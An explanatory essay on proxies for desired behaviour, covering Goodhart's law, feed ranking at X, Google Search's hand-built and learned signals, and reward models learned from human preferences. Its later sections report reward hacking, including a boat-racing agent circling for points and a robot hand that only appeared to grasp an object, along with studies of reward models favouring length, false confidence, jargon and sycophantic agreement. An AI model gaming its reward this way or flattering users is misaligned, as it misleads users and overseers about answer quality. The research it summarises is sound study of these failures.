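# Transparent Hand-Built Proxies and Opaque Learned Proxies for Desired Behavior

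## What a proxy is, and how hand-built and learned ones differ

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target, which is something people want but cannot measure directly. Search engines, social media feeds, content moderation and the training of language models all depend on proxies, because a computer can sort, block or reward only by something it can compute, and nobody has a formula for a useful search result or an honest answer. Engineers can write a proxy by hand, as a rule or formula that a colleague can read. They can also collect examples of good and bad results and have a program fit a model to them, but the model usually contains so many numbers that a person learns little from reading them.

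The operator of a social media feed may want to show people posts worth their time. That worth is the target, but servers can't record it. They record clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behavior in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. An operator who ranks posts by clicks assumes that more clicks mean more relevant posts. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) finds that this assumption underlies the common use of click rates.

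A click is some evidence of worth, but Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people also reply because a post made them angry, click to find out what a post is about, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured part of the gap between engagement and worth. They asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. The survey answers are themselves a proxy for worth, though probably a closer one than clicks.

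### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the proxy, the number people aim at, rather than what they actually want.

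Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, which the feed can illustrate in three steps.

1. Selecting for clicks also selects for error. Treat a post's click score as its worth plus an error, and suppose that the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. A post that scores 2 points above average then owes, on average, 1 point to worth and 1 to error. At 4 points above average the split is 2 and 2. The posts still get better as the operator selects harder, but the gap between score and worth keeps growing. No inexact measure escapes this.
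2. Hard selection reaches posts unlike the ones on which anybody checked the proxy. Clicks may track worth well among ordinary headlines, while the most-clicked headline in a million belongs to a type that hardly occurred in the sample. Here worth can fall as clicks rise.
3. People respond. Writers find out that clicks bring readers, and they write for clicks. This is gaming: people change what they do to raise a proxy without serving the target.

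A related failure can occur without an opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a proxy fitted to examples may come to score length itself. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers of the same quality.

The harm from selecting on a proxy depends heavily on the proxy's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their model, which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Among the top scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal fades extremely slowly if the errors follow a bell curve, but turns negative if they follow a power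 law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution.

By their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, an operator whose proxy correlates with the goal at 0.9 across all candidates can safely select roughly the top half, but no smaller share. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. Their approximation for bell-curve errors allows much stronger selection. At 0.99, the correlation among top scorers stays clearly positive until the operator is picking about one candidate in fifty billion. A large feed shows each user a tiny fraction of the available posts, so its operator can't rely much on a good average correlation without also knowing about the rare, large errors, which are the hardest to sample. The model assumes that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's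 law*, dropped that assumption and found that the effect is qualitatively the same when both the goal and the errors have thin tails.

### Who set the proxy, and whether anyone can read it

The usual contrast between transparent hand-built proxies and opaque learned ones merges two questions. One is whether people or a fitting procedure set the proxy. The other is whether a person can read the result well enough to predict what will score highly. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, as the four examples in this grid show.

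| | A person can read it | A person cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| **People set it** | A short formula: clicks plus five times replies | A tangle of thousands of hand-written rules |
| **A fitting procedure set it** | A small regression with three coefficients | A neural reward model |

Anyone reading the short formula can see that a reply counts as much as five clicks. To get the small regression, the operator might ask a few thousand users to rate posts, then have a program find the coefficients on clicks, reading time and reports that best predict the ratings. Anyone can still read these coefficients, even though no person chose them.

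Milli and colleagues built something close to this for Twitter in 2020. They specified by hand which behaviors depend on which (a user may have to click a tweet before replying to it), and they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value it. They estimated most of the rest from data. In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. A critic can read and dispute that ordering, but the model's inferences from combinations of behaviors are harder to understand, so readability is a matter of degree.

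The tangle of rules is opaque for a different reason. Each rule is easy to understand by itself, but their interactions are not. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has a much smaller set of rules that decide whether a post may appear at all. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through X's published code, the first rule that drops a post ends the evaluation, dropping one post can remove the replies beneath it, and 26 checks do not apply when the viewer follows the author. An engineer can still trace a single post through thousands of rules like these, but it is harder to predict what the whole set will do to a new kind of post.

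A neural reward model is trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. It can contain billions of parameters, none of which has a plain meaning by itself.

"Hand-built signal" refers to the cell containing the short formula, and "learned proxy" refers to the cell containing the reward model. The other two cells help show which difference matters. If auditors did as well with a fitted regression as with a hand-written formula, then the difficulty of reading neural networks, rather than the fact that they are learned, would explain why auditors struggle with them.

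### The layers of a scoring system

Few working systems fit in a single cell. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed, a post passes through several layers before reaching a user.

The inputs include the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts that the user follows. A predictor then estimates how likely this user is to take each of many actions on the post, from liking it to reporting it. X's predictor is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Next come the weights, the numbers that set how much each prediction counts in the combined score:

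final score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, posts past an age limit and posts with words that the user has muted. After scoring, they remove deleted posts, spam and gore.

X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but that describes only how the predictor judges relevance. The weights are constants in a configuration file, the age limit is a written threshold, and a written rule lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The filters combine hand-written rules with trained classifiers for detecting spam.

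Any of these layers could be learned instead of hand-built, or hand-built instead of learned. An operator could replace the neural predictor with a simple count of how often people have clicked an author's earlier posts, or replace hand-set weights with fitted ones, as the 2020 work on Twitter did. A preference can also move from one layer to another and remain in the system. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that this happened at X, where earlier code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts and biases now sit inside the trained model. The transparency of each layer therefore has to be assessed separately.

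### False positives, false negatives, precision and recall

A proxy with a cut-off makes yes-or-no decisions. It can accept something it should reject (a false positive) or reject something it should accept (a false negative). Suppose 200 of 1,000 available posts are worthwhile, and the feed accepts every post whose predicted chance of a click exceeds some threshold. The figures below are invented.

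| Threshold | Worthwhile, accepted | Not worthwhile, accepted (false positives) | Worthwhile, rejected (false negatives) | Not worthwhile, rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 140 | 40 | 660 | 160/300 = 53% | 160/200 = 80% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 120 | 780 | 80/100 = 80% | 80/200 = 40% |

Precision is the share of accepted posts that are worthwhile. Recall is the share of worthwhile posts that the feed accepts. Raising the threshold here improves precision but halves recall, so the better setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The percentage of correct decisions can be misleading. A feed that rejected all 1,000 posts would be right 80% of the time while showing users nothing.

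Work on spam often uses the opposite convention: the classifier detects spam, so a "false positive" is a legitimate post that it flagged. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses the term this way when it discusses classifiers tuned for high recall, which catch more spam but also flag more legitimate posts. X accepts that tradeoff more readily for posts it recommends from strangers than for posts from accounts the user follows.

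Someone has to judge which posts are worthwhile before any of these figures can be calculated. In practice, people label a sample, and their mistakes carry over into both percentages.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a proxy assigns it a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and checking programs as the usual sources of the reward. According to the survey, high reward goes along with real quality early in training. Strong optimization later pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial marks of quality dominate the scores of those outputs. This is the second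 step of the feed example, but it is harder to deal with because a model in training can produce outputs nobody has written, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model raises its reward without serving the target, though some reserve the term for cases in which performance on the target falls.

### Four grounds of comparison

**Auditability** is how far someone can find out, by reading or testing, what a proxy will reward. An experimenter could measure it by giving auditors the proxy and a fixed number of hours, then asking them to predict which post in each of a set of new pairs will score higher. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right. Running the trial once with the source code and once with only the ability to submit test posts would show how much reading and testing each contribute.

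**Resistance to gaming** is how well the target holds up as people or a training process drive up the proxy. For training, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a measure called the normalised drop height. Researchers train on the proxy under increasing optimisation pressure, record the true reward at each level on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the highest value from the value at full pressure. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop height is −0.3. If the true reward never falls, the drop height is zero. This method works only where the researchers know the true reward, which rules out most real products. For gaming by people, an operator could pay testers to raise the scores of poor posts and record how many hours each success takes.

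**Cost of upkeep** is the staff time, fresh labels and computing needed each year to keep a proxy's precision and recall at a stated level as the content changes. Proxies have to be compared at the same level, because one that nobody maintains uses none of these resources but may lose precision and recall.

**Failure visibility** is how soon and how clearly people can see that a proxy in use has departed from its target. The delay runs from the day the departure began to the day someone responsible noticed it. Investigators can often date the start afterwards by relabeling stored samples, or an operator can introduce a known fault and time how long it takes to be noticed. To measure clarity, they can record whether the first report identified the layer at fault. Using only past incidents makes detection look faster than it is, because the average leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

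## Hand-built signals in Google Search

Google Search ranks web pages by combining many signals, and its engineers have long preferred signals they can understand. The fullest public account of how they make these signals comes from the antitrust case the US government brought against Google in 2020. The exhibits include the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of two calls with senior engineers, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) and *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Hyung-Jin Kim started Google's page quality team, and Nayak is a vice president of search.

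Both documents come from an interested party. Google's lawyers and its expert witness joined the calls while the court was considering what data Google would have to share with competitors. Google was arguing that sharing data would let rivals copy its signals, and both engineers repeatedly made the same argument. Their description of how the signals work is easier to trust, because Google employees gave much the same account years earlier, when Google did not face a possible order to share data.

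### From measurements to signals

A raw signal is a simple measurement, such as the number of links to a page. Google uses more than 100 of them, according to Nayak. A raw number usually makes a poor score. A visitor who stays on a page for 50 seconds rather than 5 probably found something useful, but an increase from 500 seconds to 545 means very little.

Engineers therefore look at the data and fit a curve. Kim's example is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

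score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the measurement, m is the midpoint at which the score reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a hypothetical signal for time spent on a page has a midpoint of 30 seconds and k = 0.1. A 10-second visit scores 0.12, a 50-second visit scores 0.88, and any visit longer than 90 seconds scores nearly 1. If an engineer decides that 0.88 is too high for 50 seconds, they can move the midpoint to 60 seconds, which lowers that score to 0.27. Kim described hand-crafting as working out the thresholds for all these curves. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint manually.

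Most signals are less extreme. For these, Kim said, Google runs a regression on the content and structure of pages, users' clicks, and labels from human raters. Google's "hand-crafted" signals therefore include fitted formulas as well as formulas that people wrote directly, but engineers can read and change the numbers in either kind.

Google then combines raw signals into top-level ones. The court's 2025 opinion on remedies, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), compares a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, resting on layers of smaller signals. Nayak gave the form of the combination:

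top-level signal = sum of (weight × logarithm of a raw signal)

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 links to 100 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so a spammer has to keep multiplying the number of links to keep gaining. Google also designs each signal to be monotonic, so raising it always moves a page in the same direction. If more links can only help, an engineer investigating a page that ranks too low can rule out too many links as the cause. In a neural network, an extra link can help or hurt depending on everything else about the page, unless the designers build in monotonicity.

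One top-level signal, topicality, measures how well a page matches the query. It combines three fundamental signals that Google calls ABC: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long earlier users stayed before returning to the results). Another top-level signal, Q*, measures a page's quality and trustworthiness and stays mostly the same across queries.

### Finding the signal that put the wrong page first

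During the call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. It showed how the system had interpreted the query, for example by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". A table listed the ten results with their top-level signals and final scores, and another view could compare any two results signal by signal.

The example below imitates that comparison. All its numbers and weights are invented. Someone searches for how to descale a kettle, and a copied article (B) ranks above the manufacturer's own guide (A). Logarithms are base 10. How Google combines top-level signals into the final score is not public, so the example adds them.

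| | Page A | Page B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the page (weight 1) | 100, giving 2 | 10,000, giving 4 | +2 |
| Query words in the text (weight 2) | 10, giving 2 | 10, giving 2 | 0 |
| Seconds visitors stayed (weight 1) | 100, giving 2 | 10, giving 1 | −1 |
| **Topicality** (sum of the rows above) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| **Quality** | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| **A learned signal** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Final score** | 10 | 10.5 | +0.5 |

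Page B leads by half a point. Page A scores higher on quality and the two pages tie on the learned signal, so the fault must be in topicality. Within topicality, page B scores higher only on links. The engineer looks up the links and finds that 9,901 of the 10,000 come from sites with the same owner.

Halving the weight on links fixes this query, since page A then scores 9 and page B 8.5, but it also changes the ranking for every other query. Counting each owner once is a narrower repair. It leaves page B with 100 links and a score of 8.5, while page A keeps its 10.

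If the learned signal had put page B ahead, the table would have shown that just as clearly, but there would have been no rows under that signal to open. The engineer would have known which signal was at fault but not why, and could only have lowered its weight or retrained it.

Kim said Google makes most of its signals by hand so that engineers know what to fix if anything breaks. He said Microsoft builds very complex machine learning systems for its search engine, Bing, which makes faults hard to locate, and that deep learning has made this worse. Kim called Google's practice a big advantage over Bing.

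Microsoft has described a different approach. Bing's Frédéric Dubut said that its ranking team wanted an algorithm that orders pages as human raters would if they followed Bing's guidelines. In remarks quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing: Machine Learning Leads To More Human Like Ranking In Search*, he argued that this takes an algorithm that generalizes well, and that modern machine learning is very good at generalizing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing: To Use Machine Learning; You Have To Be Okay With It Not Being Perfect* (2019) quotes him as saying that anyone who uses machine learning in a live product has to be comfortable with a model that is occasionally wrong. The same article reports that at least 90% of Bing's search relies on machine learning.

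The court found that Google had used exclusive distribution deals to keep rivals from getting the queries and data they needed to compete, so Google's much larger market share doesn't settle the argument in Kim's favor. A fair test would introduce similar faults into both systems and measure how long each takes to repair, but Kim gave no such figures.

### Links, content farms and clicks

Being able to read a signal helps engineers repair it, but it does not stop people from gaming it. PageRank, the innovation that first set Google apart, scores a page by the number and importance of the links pointing to it. In its textbook form, each page divides its own score among the pages it links to:

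score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × sum of (score of each linking page ÷ number of links on that page)

N is the number of pages on the web, and the average score is 1/N. Spammers can exploit this score because anyone can make pages. Suppose a spammer sets up a link farm of 1,000 pages, each linking only to the page the spammer wants to promote. Nobody links to the farm pages, so each scores 0.15/N and passes on 85% of that. Together they add 127.5/N to the promoted page, which ends up with about 128 times the average score.

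Kim described today's PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, which feeds into the quality score. By that measure, the 1,000 pages have no effect unless a trusted site, or one close to it, links to them. The defense depends on someone choosing the good sources well.

Content farms exploited the signals on a larger scale. They paid students 50 cents an article, Kim said, and published thousands of articles on each topic. Google's anchor signal scored a document partly by how many others linked to it, and Nayak recalled that advertisers built large websites full of useless text to win search traffic and show ads. Engineers could see from the readable signals why the farms ranked well, but changing a threshold wasn't enough because they lacked a measure of quality. Google set up the page quality team around 2008 to work out which sources were authoritative, and its engineers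 had to develop new signals. Kim said that people still complain about quality and that AI has made the problem worse.

Clicks are also a flawed signal, though they seem to show more directly what users want. An early Google signal compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. Engineers found that it favored links already at the top, because people tend to click the first result. Nayak gave the example of "currency conversion", where the first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet its extra clicks help keep it first.

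In a hypothetical example, the first position normally gets clicks from 30% of searchers and the second from 15%. The page now in first place gets 27% and the page in second gets 18%. The first page has the higher raw rate, but dividing each rate by the normal rate for its position gives 0.9 for the first page and 1.2 for the second, so the second page scores higher. A Google engineer developed a version of the signal that accounts for position, though its formula is not public.

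Navboost, one of Google's main click signals, is a lookup table that records how often users clicked each document for each query over the past 13 months, with separate counts by location and device type. An engineer can read any row, but the table doesn't show why people clicked, and it doesn't help with pages that nobody has clicked yet.

*Logging & Ranking*, an internal Google talk, describes how engineers interpret such records. They start with a small amount of "ground truth", such as human ratings, and look for behavior that correlates with good and bad results. The patterns are only statistical and can be the opposite of what one would expect. For example, someone who clicks three results has probably found three bad ones, because the query was hard.

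Danny Goodwin, in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* (2023), reproduces internal Google slides that call clicks a "proxy objective". According to the slides, ranking by predicted clicks alone would promote click-bait and pornography and push down official pages. The slides still recommend predicting clicks, boosting the results that users are likely to click, and then fixing the problems with quality and relevance. Nayak stated in 2025 that Google avoids "simply" predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them. His statement is consistent with the plan in the slides only if those fixes have a large effect on rankings.

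### Why learned signals came late

Google had a learned alternative to its hand-tuned formula by 2008. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes a blog post by the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman, who had heard from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, that the company's best learned model was as good as the formula on its own quality measures, and sometimes better. Google ran the model in parallel, according to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), but did not use it to rank results.

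Norvig suggested two reasons. The experts who had written the formula believed, out of hubris, that they could beat a model. The team also feared catastrophic errors on queries very unlike the training data, and thought a hand-built formula was less prone to them. A model could match the formula's average quality and still return terrible results for a few queries. But the account is second-hand, and it describes what the team believed, with no test of whether the formula did better on unusual queries.

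Hand-built signals can also fail badly. Nayak recalled reports that Google returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur". Google then changed the ranking so reliable pages came first. A likely cause is that pages denying the Holocaust closely match the wording of such a question, while historians seldom discuss whether it happened. Nayak concluded that diverse results are useful for an ambiguous name like "Michael Jordan" but harmful when they make room for a falsehood. People outside Google reported the failure before the company noticed it, even though its signals were readable. Kim said engineers can adjust how a signal treats such edge cases, including in response to public criticism.

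Amit Singhal, who ran Google Search for many years, shared the team's caution. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that he hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it could be unpredictable and opaque. He still approved releasing RankBrain, Google's first major learned ranking signal, across all of search in early 2015.

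RankBrain turns words into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. This helped with the 15% of daily queries that Google had never seen before. Google's Greg Corrado told Clark (2015), in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, that within months RankBrain was the third most important of hundreds of signals. He said the other signals came from people's insights and involved "no learning". That doesn't fit well with Kim's later account of regressions on clicks and ratings, unless Corrado meant only learning by neural networks.

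In a much-repeated test of RankBrain, Google asked its search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one its search engine would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. This shows that RankBrain was better at predicting Google's own ranking, but not that it ranked pages better for users. Corrado's other comparison is better evidence of RankBrain's value. He said that turning it off would hurt users as much as forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia.

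Singhal announced his retirement in February 2016, and Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, its head of machine learning. Fortune's *Google's Search Guru to Step Down* (2016) presented the appointment as a sign of the company's growing emphasis on AI. Google still preferred readable signals after the change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm* (2017) reported that Google's Gary Illyes said machine learning would not take over most of the ranking because it is too hard to debug. At the antitrust trial in 2023, Nayak called it "risky" for anyone to turn everything over to deep learning systems, because that would make ranking very hard to control.

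Google misses some patterns by relying on people to find them, as its slides show. About a million human ratings are more than enough to tune curves, which have few adjustable numbers, but too few to show in detail how people search. For example, pages with "dvm" in the title, for Doctor of Veterinary Medicine, ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". A test set of 15,000 queries contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click records contained about a million. A learned model can pick up thousands of such patterns that no engineer would have time to look for.

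### Splitting learned signals into readable parts

Google has limited the risk partly by running RankBrain, a learned model, only after readable signals have cut tens of thousands of candidate pages to a few hundred. RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30, according to Goodwin's summary of the trial testimony. Google does this mainly because RankBrain is expensive to run, but it also means RankBrain can't bring up a page that the earlier stages rejected.

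DeepRank, a later signal built on the language model BERT, has taken over some of RankBrain's work. Nayak testified that it had learned something about language and the world, but that he would be "hard-pressed" to say exactly what. By 2025, according to Nayak, Google had found that it could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling its traditional ones, and that combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones improved results. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make signals based on language models more transparent by splitting them into components, though he knew little about the details.

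This could give engineers the missing rows in the kettle example. A learned score of 1.0 might break down into 0.7 for matching the topic and 0.3 for apparent expertise. The breakdown would help less if the parts accounted for only some of the score, because the rest would stay opaque. It would also help less if a part that resembles a familiar signal on ordinary pages behaved differently on unusual ones, which are the cases that worried Norvig's colleagues. Google has not published information on either point.

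RankEmbed works earlier in the process, where it can add pages that ordinary word matching would miss. It represents the query and each page as vectors and compares them with a single multiplication, which makes it extremely fast. Nayak testified at trial that RankEmbedBERT, the later version, had particularly helped with rare queries, but according to notes of his 2025 call, RankEmbed is sometimes poor on them. Both can be true if it usefully supplements the other signals but does badly alone.

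### How easily others could copy the signals

Google's engineers said its signals took years to develop but would be easy to reverse-engineer. A leak of internal documents had already revealed the names of some ranking components. Kim said the documents alone would not be enough to reconstruct the signals, because they lacked the curves and thresholds, but that data on queries and clicks would probably be enough. Nayak thought a few hundred query-result pairs could be enough to approximate certain signals.

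The claim suited Google's case, but it is plausible for simple curves. Two numbers define a sigmoid, so anyone who can see enough inputs and outputs can work out its shape. The simplicity that helps Google's engineers understand a curve also makes it easier for outsiders with that data to recover it, though whether this would help spammers is a separate question. Opacity doesn't offer complete protection either. Nayak noted that a competitor could train its own deep learning model to imitate Google's rankings without obtaining the signals.

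The court did not decide whether Google was right about copying. It refused to make Google share its quality and popularity signals for other reasons, including gaps in the evidence about how much those signals depended on user data. But it ordered Google to give qualified competitors a spam score for each page in its index, along with the records of user behavior behind Navboost and RankEmbed, though not the models built from those records.

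### Search built around language models

In January 2025 Nayak said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models playing a larger part in finding, ranking and presenting results. Computing time was one constraint. Google had found an earlier language model, MUM, too slow to run on every query, so it used MUM to train smaller models instead.

Since then, Google has mostly announced changes to what users see. In May 2026 it introduced a search box that expands for longer questions and accepts images, videos and files, as part of merging AI and traditional web search, according to GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026). Google has also said that AI Mode, its conversational search, may show ordinary web results when confidence in an AI answer's quality is low, as eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* reports. Ordinary ranking therefore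 remains a fallback, but Google has not said how much of it still uses curves that engineers can read.

According to the court record, when Google's Gemini models look up web pages before answering, they use a service called FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed's learned signals. FastSearch is faster than ordinary search, but it retrieves fewer documents and its results are worse.

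## Reward models learned from human preferences

An engineer who builds a proxy by hand has to choose something measurable that correlates with the target, such as links to a page or the time visitors spend on it. For some targets nobody can do this well, though most people can recognize a good result. Developers can instead learn a proxy by showing people pairs of results, recording which one each person prefers, and fitting a reward model that predicts those choices.

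### The boat race and the backflip

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a hand-built signal failed in the video game CoastRunners. The point of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, but its score rewards hitting targets along the route rather than progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent to raise the score, assuming that a high score meant good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

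The scoring rule was readable, but foreseeing the failure also required noticing where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared. Once the agent had learned to exploit this, anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried learning the reward from human preferences. In one task, a person trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picking the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

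For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code, which amounts to this:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Anyone reading the hand-written reward formula can see that it gives the robot more reward for spinning backward faster and higher up. The formula worked, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human choices. This evidence covers only one task, and the researchers both supplied the feedback and judged the elegance. Their tests on eight standard robotics tasks are better evidence because each task had a known reward to measure against. Training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the known reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first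 level of Q*bert.

People can also choose wrongly. In another experiment, a robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators approved of, but the evaluators couldn't judge depth. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues to the scene.

### From choices to a score

For a language model, the procedure usually runs as follows.

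1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it outputs a single number.
3. A formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would pick answer A over answer B.
4. A fitting program adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made more probable.
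5. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the S-shaped curve that Google's engineers fit to their raw signals, applied to the difference between two scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.82. The fitting program adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if they picked B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction. Adding 10 points to both scores would leave the difference unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with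 another.

In step 5, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

reward = score − λ × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed since training began, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that change. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those that people compared, for which the scores are most reliable.

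A reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that training requires. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model provided the reward for the rest. But the feedback had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining the reward model slows the divergence from human preferences, but each round helps less than the last.

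### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly reward models favor long answers, using three sets of preference data. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. On the general questions, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in score remained.

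They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a set limit. The model trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may favor long answers. That can't explain the whole result, because the formula-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time.

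Removing the bias toward longer answers is difficult. The researchers balanced the data for general questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, apparently because much of what it had learned from this data was to favor length.

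Developers have since tried to filter this bias toward longer answers out of their training data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They had a language model pad correct solutions to school math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution to a wrong one equally often with or without the padding. An older model favored the padded solutions, while several newer ones penalized them, so that a short wrong solution could score higher than a long correct one.

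*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how training can optimize more strongly for some superficial features when developers correct for another, because several such features each carry some information about quality. An engineer can at least see the remaining terms in a hand-built formula.

### Confidence, jargon and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer carried this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer stated with doubt. Training a model on these scores would teach it to sound sure whether or not it was right.

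In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated reward models' errors from people's tastes. They rewrote answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Reward models disagreed with it on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists.

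The training data suggest how a slight preference among labelers can grow in a reward model. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labelers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon probably accompanied expertise in many of those answers. Reward models trained on the data still favored jargon in the rewritten pairs, where it added nothing.

The bias toward agreement is different because people share it. In the rewritten pairs, reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did. Fitting human preferences more accurately would therefore not remove this bias, since the model has learned a real human preference that conflicts with the goal of honest answers.

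In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same preference in data that Anthropic had used for training. They use "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to choose more truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

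The regression, with 23 readable weights, predicted 71.3% of choices on new, ordinary pairs. An opaque preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did only slightly better, at about 72%. GPT-4 produced the features, so only the final step, weighting them, was readable. Nobody tested whether the regression would stay as accurate as the preference model if a language model were trained to score well on it.

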